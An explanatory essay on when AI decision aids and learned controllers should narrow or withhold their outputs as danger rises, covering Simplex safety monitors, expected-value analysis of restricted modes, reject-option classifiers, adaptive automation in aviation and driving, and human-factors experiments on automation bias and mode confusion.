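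Suppose a lane error has a 50% chance of causing a dangerous action, an obstacle error has an 80% chance if nothing stops it, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. The formulas then give the chance of a dangerous action when both detectors fail as 90% for the learned system alone, 50% with Perception Simplex and 70% with the newer version. These percentages are invented, but others would give the same ranking or ties. The independence condition concerns how information flows between the two detectors, but both read the same sensors, so glare or heavy rain could still make both fail at once.

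Monitors are harder to build for large general-purpose models, such as those that interpret images or plan in words. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer around such models in vehicles and robots. They point out that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly. They would translate what the model perceives into an explicit description of objects, positions and uncertainties, which conventional software can then check. They acknowledge that the translation can be wrong, and their plan is a research agenda rather than a tested design. A pendulum's monitor needs only two angles and two speeds, but for a decision aid that reads a patient's notes, someone must first define what the state includes.

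### Why the guarantee does not extend to advice

When a Simplex monitor rejects a command, the motors never receive it. The safe controller acts instead, which keeps the system recoverable, and step two of the proof depends on this. A decision aid has no such control over the patient. It can replace a ranking of treatments with a protocol step, but the patient's next state depends on what the nurse does.

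In the vehicle example, suppose the monitor sounds a warning instead of applying the brakes. A driver who reacts in 1.5 s covers another 15.5 m at 10.3 m/s, so the warning has to come when the wall is about 29 m away. If the driver takes 3 s to react, the warning has to come at about 45 m, and if the driver ignores it, no distance is enough. A guarantee would need an upper limit on human reaction time, which nobody can prove.

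*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) lists ways for advice to fail after it is displayed and before anyone acts on it, using the example of an imaginary AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. The sequence may change too often to follow, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to work out. After a few such experiences, the controller may ignore the assistant or accept its advice without understanding it. Each of these failures could happen even if every recommendation were correct. The example illustrates a method for finding risks at the design stage and does not measure how often the failures occur.

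Chattering is also a different problem when the output goes to a person. Larwood and colleagues note that hysteresis can steady an output that flips at a single threshold, but may not always be possible in more complex systems. For a motor, the gap between thresholds has to be wide enough to prevent wear and instability, whereas a nurse needs each mode to last long enough to read, understand and act on, which takes seconds or minutes rather than milliseconds. A decision aid can easily wait that long before leaving a restricted mode, but if the patient is getting worse, it may have to change the screen while the nurse is still reading it.

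Engineers can prove less about an advisory system. They can show that nothing outside the permitted set A₁ appears on the screen while the severity score is 7 or higher, and they can give the same kind of proof for limits that ordinary code enforces on a language model's output. This is useful because it rules out a whole class of dangerous recommendations. But the proof covers only what is displayed, and the patient's safety still depends on the protocol, the score and the staff.

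Some systems avoid the problem by keeping the advice separate from the safety function. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed a learned model to help operators who refuel ships with hydrogen. If gas leaks, the model estimates the leak rate and forecasts where the gas will build up, with a margin of uncertainty. A separate emergency shutdown system, run by conventional logic, automatically closes the valves when the gas is concentrated enough to burn, even if the forecast is wrong or the operators ignore it. Good advice gives operators a chance to act earlier and avoid a costly shutdown. The researchers tested the forecasts on laboratory data from a gas-filled channel but did not test whether they improved operators' decisions.

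This arrangement follows a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which treats an AI system as easier to approve when it has no part in the safety function. The report also recommends a conventional backup or a supervisor that limits a model to a safe subset of actions, the two ideas behind graduated operating modes. The hydrogen system can leave its advice unrestricted because closing a valve puts the fuel line in a safe state, but no equivalent action exists for an unstable patient.

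## Decision analysis of when narrowing the output reduces harm

No proof can show that restricted advice keeps a patient safe, so designers have to estimate whether it reduces harm on average. They also have to answer a simple objection. If the decision aid valued every option correctly and its user could absorb the advice at no cost, removing options could never improve the best choice. If V(a) is the true value of option a, and the protocol set A₁ lies inside the routine set A₀, then

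max V(a) over A₁ ≤ max V(a) over A₀.

The full list includes the best protocol step, so a user who always takes the best item on the full list does at least as well as one who takes that step.

The reasoning is sound, so restriction is justified only if one of the two assumptions fails. The assumption that the aid values treatments correctly is the more likely to fail. The aid ranks treatments by estimated value, so those it overrates tend to appear at the top. Suppose the protocol step is worth 70 to a patient and ten other treatments are worth 60 each. The aid values the protocol step correctly but has a 10% chance of valuing each of the others at 80. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one overrated treatment outranks the protocol step is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%, so the top recommendation is usually wrong even though each estimate is at least 90% likely to be right.

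The model probably overrates treatments more often in dangerous or rare situations, because its training data contain fewer similar patients. Restricting the output then helps if the remaining options are better verified than the ones removed. A protocol that a committee wrote using evidence from clinical trials may meet this condition. The model's three highest-ranked treatments would not, because the overrated treatments would be among them.

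The assumption that advice has no downside fails when reading it takes time. If a nurse needs 40 seconds to compare ten treatments but 5 seconds to read one instruction, showing only the instruction lets treatment start 35 seconds sooner. Experiments with operators are needed to measure how much time people save in practice.

A designer could keep every option and correct much of the overrating by marking down treatments with uncertain estimates or pinning the protocol step to the top of the list. But this requires a good idea of how uncertain each estimate is, which people may not have in a rare emergency. Restricting the options is a cruder correction that requires less knowledge.

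### The net benefit of a restricted mode

Expected-value decision theory weighs each possible outcome by its probability. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies it to the question of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The inputs are the rates of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of their decisions, and how often failures occur. Similar inputs give the value of a restricted mode:

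- π is the share of cases that are high-risk.
- β is the rate of missed restriction among high-risk cases.
- α is the rate of false restriction among low-risk cases.
- g is the value lost by one false restriction.
- L is the loss from one serious harm.
- qF and qR are the probabilities of serious harm in a high-risk case under full and restricted output.

Every case falls into one of four groups, and the restricted mode changes the outcome in only two of them.

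| Case | Share of all cases | Gain over full-capability operation |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, restricted | π(1 − β) | (qF − qR)L |
| High-risk, not restricted | πβ | 0 |
| Low-risk, restricted | (1 − π)α | −g |
| Low-risk, not restricted | (1 − π)(1 − α) | 0 |

If Δ = (qF − qR)L is the harm that restriction prevents in an average high-risk case, multiplying each share by its gain and adding the results gives

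net benefit per case = π(1 − β)Δ − (1 − π)αg.

The following numbers are illustrative. On a ward where 2% of cases are high-risk, the trigger misses 10% of those and fires falsely in 5% of the others. A false restriction costs 1 unit and a serious harm costs 1,000. The probability of serious harm in a high-risk case is 6% with the full ranking and 1% with the protocol. Then Δ = 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and the net benefit is

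0.02 × 0.9 × 50 − 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.900 − 0.049 = +0.851.

In 1,000 cases, the aid would restrict its output for 18 high-risk patients and 49 low-risk ones. The restricted mode would be worthwhile because it would prevent about 0.9 serious harms, a benefit of 900 units against a loss of 49. Staff might well still call the trigger unreliable, because nearly three-quarters of the restrictions would be false alarms.

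Now suppose the restricted mode withholds the only manoeuvre that would work in time, such as a drug that isn't in the protocol. If this raises qR to 8%, Δ is −20 and the net benefit is

0.02 × 0.9 × (−20) − 0.049 = −0.409.

A trigger that caught every high-risk case would worsen the result to −0.449, because more patients would lose the treatment they needed.

The break-even value of Δ is (1 − π)αg / (π(1 − β)), which is 0.049 / 0.018 ≈ 2.7 here. The restricted mode therefore only has to lower the probability of serious harm from 6% to about 5.7% to offset its false restrictions. Because the stakes are so unequal, the designer mainly has to establish that Δ is positive.

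That conclusion depends on how common high-risk cases are. If only one case in 1,000 is high-risk, the break-even Δ rises to about 56, and a mode with Δ = 50 does slightly more harm than good. A hospital could therefore justify the mode in intensive care but not in a routine clinic, even with the same model, protocol and trigger.

The trigger also matters more than one would infer from the break-even figure. If the ward used the protocol for everyone, the net benefit would be 0.02 × 50 − 0.98 × 1 = +0.02 per case, so almost all of the 0.851 comes from restricting output selectively.

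#### What the formula leaves out

The restriction can harm some patients even when the average Δ is positive. Suppose the protocol lowers the probability of serious harm from 6% to 1% for nine in ten high-risk patients, but raises it to 50% for the tenth, whose illness fits no protocol. The average qR is then 5.9%, Δ is only 1, and the net benefit is −0.031. This is a good reason to let a nurse reopen the full ranking by hand, although the nurse would have to recognise such a patient in time.

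The formula also treats a missed restriction as equal to full-capability operation. A missed restriction may be worse, because staff who have learned that the aid changes its screen in an emergency may take an unchanged screen as a sign that all is well. If this added ten percentage points to the probability of serious harm in missed cases, it would reduce the benefit by 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.2 per case, or nearly a quarter. False restrictions may also reduce the benefit indirectly if they lead staff to ignore the mode, since qR would then move back towards qF.

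Both qF and qR also depend on what nurses do with the advice, so nobody can measure them by testing the model alone.

### When an intermediate mode beats an on/off switch

The same arithmetic can show whether protocol mode is worth having, or whether the aid might as well shut down. In another illustrative example, the aid has three modes:

| Mode | Probability of serious harm in a high-risk case | Value lost in a low-risk case |
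|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 6% | 0 |
| Protocol | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| Off | 1% | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the current patient is high-risk, given the trigger's reading. Moving from the full ranking to the protocol prevents 45 units of expected harm if the patient is high-risk and adds 0.4 if not, so it reduces expected harm when 45p > 0.4(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.9%. Moving from the protocol to turning the aid off prevents another 5 units if the patient is high-risk and adds another 0.6 if not, so it reduces expected harm only when p is above about 11%. The best policy is therefore graduated: the full ranking when p is below 0.9%, the protocol between 0.9% and 11%, and the aid turned off above 11%.

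Protocol mode is worth including because it provides 90% of the harm reduction for 40% of the cost. In general, an intermediate mode's share of the harm reduction has to exceed its share of the cost. If protocol mode cost 0.95 units instead of 0.4, it would not be the best choice at any value of p, and a switch between the other two modes would work as well with one less mode to explain.

This example assumes that staff manage high-risk patients well without the aid, which may be false when there is no safe state. If switching the aid off raised the probability of harm to 8%, protocol mode would be better than switching it off at every value of p, because it would do less harm in high-risk cases and lead to a smaller loss in the others.

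### Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain answers

The simplest version of this calculation concerns a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for deciding when such a program should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a refusal costs c. If the most likely category has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The program should therefore answer only when

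p > 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two categories and c = 0.2. The program answers "positive" if the probability of positive is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and gives no answer in between. The exact probability is not needed, since 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "positive."

Chow's rule has two modes, answering and refusing, and switches between them based on model uncertainty. Environmental risk enters through the losses assigned to wrong answers and refusals. If a wrong answer has a loss of E instead of 1, and a refusal has a loss of c, the confidence required to answer is 1 − c/E. With c = 0.2, an emergency that makes errors ten times as harmful raises this threshold from 80% to 98%, which supports restricting the output. But an emergency may also make a refusal more harmful, because the patient waits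 while someone else works out what to do. If c also rises tenfold, the threshold returns to 80%. If c rises thirtyfold, the threshold falls to 40%, and a program with only two categories should always answer, since one of them always has a probability of at least 50%.

Greater danger justifies withholding advice only if the harm from an error grows faster than the harm from having no answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a framework in which the penalty for refusal varies from case to case, so designers can account for the growing harm of having no answer if they can estimate it.

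#### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of them, which people rarely have in real problems. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), when the estimates are inaccurate, a separate threshold for each category can give a better trade-off between errors and refusals than Chow's rule does. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* notes that the probabilities are especially difficult to estimate with deep neural networks.

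*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that, under a common measure of error, the best rule for rejecting a prediction depends on the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones, with a threshold that varies from case to case. This is a useful definition of the goal, but a deployed system doesn't have the true probabilities.

Emergencies are probably among the cases where the estimates are worst. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish refusals due to ambiguity from those due to novelty. A case is ambiguous when the model cannot recover the right answer from the information it has, perhaps because two illnesses produce the same readings. It is novel when it is unlike the training data. A threshold on the model's confidence may miss novel cases.

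An environmental trigger is an example of what Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector. They describe this design as simple, transparent and compatible with any model, but often less accurate because it cannot learn from the model's mistakes. The hospital aid's severity score has the same strengths and weakness. It will restrict the output for a very sick patient even when the model is reliable for that patient's treatment, and will leave it unrestricted for a stable patient even when the model is badly wrong about that patient.

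A classifier can also return a short list of categories instead of a single answer or a refusal. Ha (1997) discusses *class-selective* rejection, which removes only the least likely categories and makes an error only if it removes the true one. Suppose a model gives five possible diagnoses probabilities of 45%, 40%, 10%, 4% and 1%. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 returns nothing. A class-selective rule could return the first two, with an 85% chance of including the right one, or the first three, with a 95% chance. This resembles an intermediate mode, except that the list depends on the model's probabilities for each case. In protocol mode the hospital fixes the list beforehand, which protects against bad probabilities but prevents the list from being adapted to the patient.

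### The opposite policy: more authority as danger rises

All of these rules make the machine do less when it may be wrong. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, argued for the opposite when a person has almost no time to act. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) summarises an analysis of engine failures during take-off. Pilots should stop if an engine fails before the aircraft reaches a decision speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions. If it has already reached V1, they should take off and then make an emergency landing.

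The rule is simple, but pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to stop. Inagaki's probability model includes the chance that the sensor gives a false alert, the chance that the pilot misreads the situation, and the harm from a wrong or late decision, which varies with the circumstances. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure, so the pilot may also hesitate.

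Inagaki compared the expected losses after an alert during takeoff and concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, the takeoff decision speed. Just below V1, the computer should have it if the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the situation.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why authority can shift from the pilot to the computer as the aircraft nears V1. Suppose that 10% of alerts are false, that the computer treats every alert as true, and that a wrong decision causes a loss of 100. The computer's expected loss per alert is 10. The pilot decides wrongly after 5% of alerts and hesitates after another 20%. At low speed, each hesitation causes a loss of 5, so the pilot's expected loss is 5 + 1 = 6. Near V1, each hesitation causes a loss of 60, so the pilot's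 expected loss rises to 5 + 12 = 17. The pilot still judges alerts more accurately than the computer, but the loss from hesitation now outweighs that advantage.

Inagaki also examined whether a better display would be enough. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, and pilots can make mistakes translating the message into an action. Inagaki argued that if pilots are to keep authority at all times, the display should show "Go" or "Abort" instead. This narrows the output from information the pilot must interpret to a single instruction. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority moved between pilot and computer.

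Some aircraft also restrict warnings during take-off. If an engine catches fire after V1, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed. The pilots are already committed to flying, so the bell could distract them without changing the decision. In the formula, the harm from withholding it for a few seconds is very small.

#### Emergency braking and ground-collision avoidance

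*Situation-adaptive autonomy* is adaptive automation that can take over decisions when time is critical. Automatic emergency braking is a familiar example. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, modelled a car whose driver fails to react when the vehicle in front slows sharply. The computer has to detect both the danger and the driver's inaction, and then either warns the driver or brakes:

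- chance that a warning prevents the accident = P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction) × P(driver responds)
- chance that braking prevents the accident = P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction).

With illustrative probabilities of 95%, 99% and 70%, a warning prevents 66% of the accidents and braking prevents 94%. Braking can never prevent a smaller share of accidents than a warning, because it removes the step that depends on the driver.

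False activations count against braking. They are equally likely under both designs, but a false warning is mostly a nuisance, while sudden braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose an unattended emergency arises in one of every 10,000 situations and an accident does 1,000 units of harm. Braking instead of warning then prevents about 0.028 units of harm per situation. If a false braking does 20 units more harm than a false warning, this advantage is lost when the system falsely detects danger in more than about 0.14% of safe situations.

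The computer can reduce false activations by waiting for more information. The delay harms a warning system more than a braking system, because a warned driver still needs time to react. Time pressure therefore favours automatic action even when the computer's accuracy has not improved.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance in combat aircraft follows the same pattern. In the system that Inagaki described in 2003, the computer first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot manoeuvres aggressively, the computer leaves the pilot in control. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer flies the recovery. This arrangement is level 6 on the ten-level scale.

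A pilot may obey a warning immediately but carry out only part of the manoeuvre. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 responded immediately to a ground-proximity warning but left the speed brakes extended from the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction of the speed brakes could have prevented the crash. Changing the number of options shown to the pilots would not have helped, because the advice was right and they accepted it.

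#### What decides between the two policies

A system can gain authority while its range of outputs narrows. As danger rises, the ground-collision system gains the authority to act, but only to perform one manoeuvre. Emergency braking likewise adds a single action, and a Simplex fallback switches to a simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which it can recover. In each case the designers chose both which outputs to permit and who or what would carry them out.

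The sign of Δ should decide the first choice. For the second, the designer has to compare the machine's errors with the person's errors and delays over the time remaining. Machine authority makes most sense when that time is shorter than a person's reaction, one action is nearly always right, the machine can carry it out fully, and a false activation does little harm. Pulling up to avoid the ground fits these conditions well, but rejecting a take-off fits less well because an unnecessary stop near V1 can send the aircraft off the end of the runway. That is why Inagaki's result depends heavily on the sensor's reliability and the chance the pilot will hesitate.

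Some designs return the whole task to a person, which is a mistake if the person is in a worse position to do it than the machine. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) proposed that a car choose its mode by expected utility, which combines safety, comfort and speed in one score. When the car approaches the limits of its operational design domain, it compares the expected utility of driving itself with that of manual driving over the next few moments. If manual driving scores higher, the car asks the driver to take over. If not, it enters an emergency mode and stops.

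They tested a simplified version on 1,000 simulated roads with rocks and puddles, and every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control. Crashes and skids fell substantially when they made handovers rarer and returned control to the car sooner. But these results came largely from their assumptions. The car always saw rocks three cells ahead and never moved more than three cells at a time, while a distracted driver saw them two cells ahead, reacted one step late and could drive faster. The first version also handed over control even when it estimated up to a 90% chance that the driver was distracted. The simulation illustrates how a handover meant as a precaution can cause a crash if the threshold is badly set, but it doesn't establish that self-driving cars are safer than their drivers. They set the thresholds by hand and left the search for better ones to later work.

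The best level of authority can also depend on what the designer wants to minimise. Inagaki describes a simulation of a steam-generator failure at a nuclear plant that compared three levels of automation. The expected completion time was shortest when the automation gave operators a limited time to veto an action, but their workload was lowest when it acted first and informed them afterwards.

People may also resist a policy that comes out best in the calculation. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, considered situation-adaptive autonomy necessary for safety but did not assume that people would accept it. Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments in which people readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to let the car block a lane change, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning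 did. They suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. A softer design stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver override it with more force. This gives less protection, but the driver can still act when the machine is wrong.

The hospital aid is a poor candidate for more authority because it cannot give a drug itself, the right treatment varies between patients, and staff usually have minutes to act. Its designers therefore have to rely on a shorter, better-verified list, and on evidence that nurses do better with that list than with the full ranking.

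## Experiments with human operators

Only experiments can show whether nurses do better with a short list than with a full ranking, because the answer depends on how people use advice. Researchers have mostly tested the components of graduated operating modes one at a time. Their results favour narrowing people's choices when the machine that narrows them performs well. They also show that a wrong instruction does more damage than wrong information, which counts against the shortest lists. None of the experiments described here narrowed the permitted outputs as danger rose and compared the result with full-capability operation, so they support the design only indirectly.

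### When the advice is wrong

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and High Workload* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two kinds of decision aid for pilots in simulated flights through icing. A *status display* shows the condition of the aircraft, while a *command display* shows the pilot how to respond. Icing is a good test case because the right response depends on where the ice forms. Pilots push the nose down to recover from a wing stall, but they must do roughly the opposite when ice on the tail causes the stall.

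The researchers varied the accuracy of the aid, the pilot's familiarity with the type of icing, when icing began, and the use of the autopilot. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the icing. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than in the baseline condition, particularly with command displays and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

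They linked the difference to *automation bias*, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. Someone with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act on a problem because the machine has raised no alarm. A command display makes the first error easier because the pilot can follow it without working out what is wrong with the aircraft.

In the hospital aid, protocol mode is a command display and alert-only mode is closer to a status display. The aid's first restriction therefore moves staff towards the type of output that did more harm when it was wrong. An invented example shows when this is a good trade. Suppose a correct command is worth 10 units and a wrong one costs 40, while correct status information is worth 8 and wrong information costs 15. If the aid is right with probability r, the expected values are:

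- command display: 10r − 40(1 − r)
- status display: 8r − 15(1 − r).

The command display is better only when r is above about 93%. The status display is better between 65% and 93%, and below 65% the staff would do better with no aid. If a model is right for 95% of routine patients and 85% of unstable ones, it should give commands for the routine patients and status information for the unstable ones. The hospital aid does the reverse, which makes sense only because its emergency instructions come from a written protocol that should be more reliable than the model.

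*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports a similar pattern outside aviation. Participants had to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. When the automation was wrong, their decisions suffered more if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organised the information. Here too, the experimenters set how often the aid was wrong. Such experiments measure how people respond to errors, so a designer still has to find out how often a particular learned model makes them.

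### Awareness and skill under high automation

People who rely on a machine can be misled when its advice is wrong. Even when it works well, they lose practice at tasks they now seldom do and pay less attention to the information those tasks depend on. Researchers call this loss of attention a fall in *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked the systems by *degree of automation*, which rises when the machine does more of a task or takes over a later stage of it. Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness and performance when the automation failed. These losses were greatest when systems moved from analysing information to selecting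 actions, which is also the difference between status and command displays.

Human-factors researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. It is relevant to graduated operating modes because a step down from advice to alerts resembles an automation failure, in that people who were receiving recommendations suddenly have to choose for themselves. With a restricted mode, staff are at least told about the change and still receive alerts, but they lack the practice they missed while the full ranking was on the screen, and this matters more the better the routine mode is.

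Jamieson and Skraaning reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that the effect did not appear when licensed operators ran a realistic nuclear-plant simulator. If they are right, findings from simpler laboratory tasks may not apply well to trained staff, who have colleagues, procedures and many other sources of information. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect.

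The dispute is hard for a designer to resolve because realistic studies with professionals are small and can miss a real effect, while larger laboratory studies can find an effect that training would remove. A ward could have staff practise without the ranking, which would be useful whichever side is right.

### Narrowing the choices in a wildfire game

In the experiments described so far, people could ignore the advice. A stricter design removes some options, and the person must choose from the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this design with 1,600 people recruited online, who each played ten rounds of a firefighting game.

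A player saw a forest of 100 tiles, some already burning. On each turn the player chose one burning tile to extinguish, and the fire then spread at random to neighbouring tiles, more easily where the trees were dense. A burning tile that the player did not extinguish burned out after three turns. The score was the number of healthy tiles left when the fire was out.

The AI was a neural network that had learned from 150,000 practice games to estimate the value of extinguishing each tile. It narrowed the player's choice as follows:

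1. The network valued every burning tile.
2. The system rescaled the values so that the best tile scored 1 and the worst scored 0.
3. It gave every tile except the best a small random boost, W, which was nearly always below 0.03.
4. It permitted the best tile and every other tile whose boosted score was within a margin ε of the best.

In symbols, the permitted set contained the best tile and each tile a for which

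q(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε,

where q(a) is the rescaled value. Suppose five burning tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.3 and 0, and ignore the boost. With ε = 0.1 the player may choose between the first two, and with ε = 0.2 among the first three. With ε = 1 all five are available, so the player is in effect alone. With ε = 0 only the best tile remains, and the player merely clicks on the AI's choice.

Straitouri and colleagues tried many values of ε, with 400 game instances for each. People did best with ε around 0.1, which gave them a narrow set of options but usually still left some choice. At that setting, they earned an average reward 29.65% higher than people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the AI playing alone. Both differences were statistically significant.

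The reward counted tiles that caught fire as losses, so a 30% improvement means roughly 30% fewer tiles lost, not 30% more saved. If people alone lost 40 tiles, the AI alone would lose about 28.8 and the two together about 28.1. The AI alone would therefore have achieved about 94% of the improvement that the two made together. Adding a person improved the result slightly, at least when the players had a short tutorial and no special training.

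The benefit of offering several options might be larger where people know things the machine does not. Straitouri and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has talked to the patient. A nurse who has noticed an allergy bracelet could use that knowledge to choose between two permitted drugs, but not if the aid permitted only one. This is a reason to keep a few options in a restricted mode when staff have time to compare them.

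The comparison also left out the main alternative to narrowing, which is to show people the AI's full ranking and let them choose any tile. People without support saw no advice at all. The experiment shows that forced narrowing can beat an unaided person and, slightly, the AI alone. A hospital would be choosing between narrowing and a full ranked list, and the experiment can't show that narrowing is the better of the two.

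The margin, ε, also stayed the same whether the fire was nearly out or about to reach dense forest. The size of the permitted set still varied from turn to turn, because the gaps between the network's values varied. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that varying the margin with the state of the game might improve results. Reducing ε as the fire became more dangerous would make their system similar to one with graduated operating modes.

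The system also took its options from the top of the network's own ranking, so it lacked the protection against model errors that a separately verified protocol gives. The method worked here because the network had trained on games like those in the study.

#### Finding the right margin

The best ε depends on both the people and the model, so Straitouri and colleagues designed a method to search for it. The random boost makes average performance change gradually with ε, so a result at one setting helps the designer estimate performance at nearby settings. The search begins by testing the middle of each half of the range from 0 to 1. It drops any interval whose results are clearly too poor for it to contain the best setting, splits the others in half, and uses more games to test the new halves.

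Because ε = 0 reproduces the AI and ε = 1 reproduces the unaided person, the best setting performs at least as well on average as either. This safeguard holds only if the designer finds that setting and later users resemble the ones in the trials. Even then, a particular group of cases can still do worse. Straitouri and colleagues say that high-stakes uses would require an extension to account for safety and fairness.

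A firefighting game can supply thousands of rounds with a clear score. One run of the search on the study's data was allotted 30,000 games. No ward has that many emergencies to experiment with, so a hospital would have to set its margin in a simulator or by judgement, and could not be sure that the value suited real patients.

### Automation that adds help when people struggle

The wildfire system kept one setting throughout. Researchers have experimented with adaptive automation for longer, but most of those systems do the opposite of graduated operating modes, giving the operator more help as workload rises or performance falls.

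Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, studied this arrangement in simulated military reconnaissance missions. Sixteen people aged 18 to 28 each completed twelve five-minute missions. They had to identify targets that a drone had found, reroute a ground robot around obstacles and answer radio messages. They also had to press a key whenever a symbol on the map moved, as a continuous test of their awareness.

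The researchers compared three conditions:

- In the *manual* condition, participants identified every target themselves.
- In the *static* condition, a simulated target-recognition system took over that job halfway through every mission.
- In the *adaptive* condition, the same system took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes.

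Participants noticed more map changes, showed better situation awareness and reported lower workload with either type of automation than without it. Adaptive automation improved change detection and reduced reported workload significantly more than static automation did. Before the halfway point, when no automation was running, the three conditions did not differ.

The advantage of adaptive over static automation is hard to interpret because the two conditions gave participants almost the same help at almost the same time. Participants in the adaptive condition did so poorly on the map test that the system took over in 60 of 64 missions, including every high-workload mission. Excluding the participants who had not received this help did not change the results. The advantage is therefore very unlikely to have come from withholding automation from people who didn't need it, which is the usual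 argument for adapting. The study is better evidence that help at a busy moment is useful than that a performance-based trigger is useful.

Such a trigger is also noisy. A person who notices 60% of map changes in the long run will catch fewer than two out of four about 18% of the time, if the events are independent. The system would then take over even though the person was coping well. Waiting for more events would make the measurement more accurate but delay the help. An environmental trigger based on a few readings of a patient's blood pressure has the same problem.

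Parasuraman and colleagues also describe automation that responds to critical events, which is closer to an environmental trigger. In their example, an aircraft activates all its defences when a sudden threat appears, so here too the machine does more as the danger grows. They point out that designers have to anticipate the events, and that the method does not account for how the operator is performing.

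Evidence that help benefits operators is not by itself evidence against restricting output, because some restrictions may also reduce their work. Target recognition took work away from overloaded operators, and protocol mode could do the same by sparing a nurse from comparing ten treatments. Alert-only mode, however, returns work to the nurse. If people under pressure benefit from having less to do, a restriction that adds to their tasks needs a stronger justification, such as data too unreliable to support any advice.

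#### Taking help away in quiet periods

Some adaptive-automation research did withdraw help, though at a different time. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants carried out several flight tasks at once while automation monitored an engine display. Some participants took over the engine task for a short period in the middle of the experiment. After the automation resumed, they detected more of its failures than participants whose automation had run throughout.

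*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) cites this work as showing that people cannot simply forget a task once a machine does all of it. It also warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when others still hold them responsible for the outcome.

The 1996 participants took over during normal operation and were better prepared when the automation later failed. A hospital aid that withdraws its ranking only in emergencies gives staff no such preparation. Occasionally hiding the ranking for routine patients would be closer to the experiment, and a mistake would do less harm.

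### Losing track of the mode

Adding or removing help changes what the machine will do next, so the operator has to know about the change. *Mode confusion* occurs when someone acts as though a system were in one mode while it is in another. This can happen even when the system is working as its designers intended.

Sarter and Woods studied the problem in airline cockpits with conventional automation. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), they watched 20 airline pilots use a flight-management system in a simulator. The pilots had little trouble with ordinary tasks. Most of their difficulties came from gaps in their understanding of the system and from losing track of its mode, and these mattered most in unusual, time-critical situations. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they argued that the risk of losing track of the mode grows when a system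 has many modes and can switch between them without a pilot's command.

Graduated operating modes are designed to change without a command, and they do so in unusual situations with little time. Their structure should limit confusion, because three modes in a fixed order are far easier to learn than a cockpit's many mode combinations, and nested permitted sets keep every output familiar. But a nurse who hasn't noticed the change may still wait for a ranking that will not appear, or take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

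An on-screen announcement of the mode helps only if the operator notices it. Before their main experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues tested how often 16 other people noticed a symbol jump two squares across the map. The participants noticed 35% of the jumps that happened while they were identifying targets, but only 13% of those that coincided with a flashing bar elsewhere on the screen. They knew that jumps would occur and had been told to report them.

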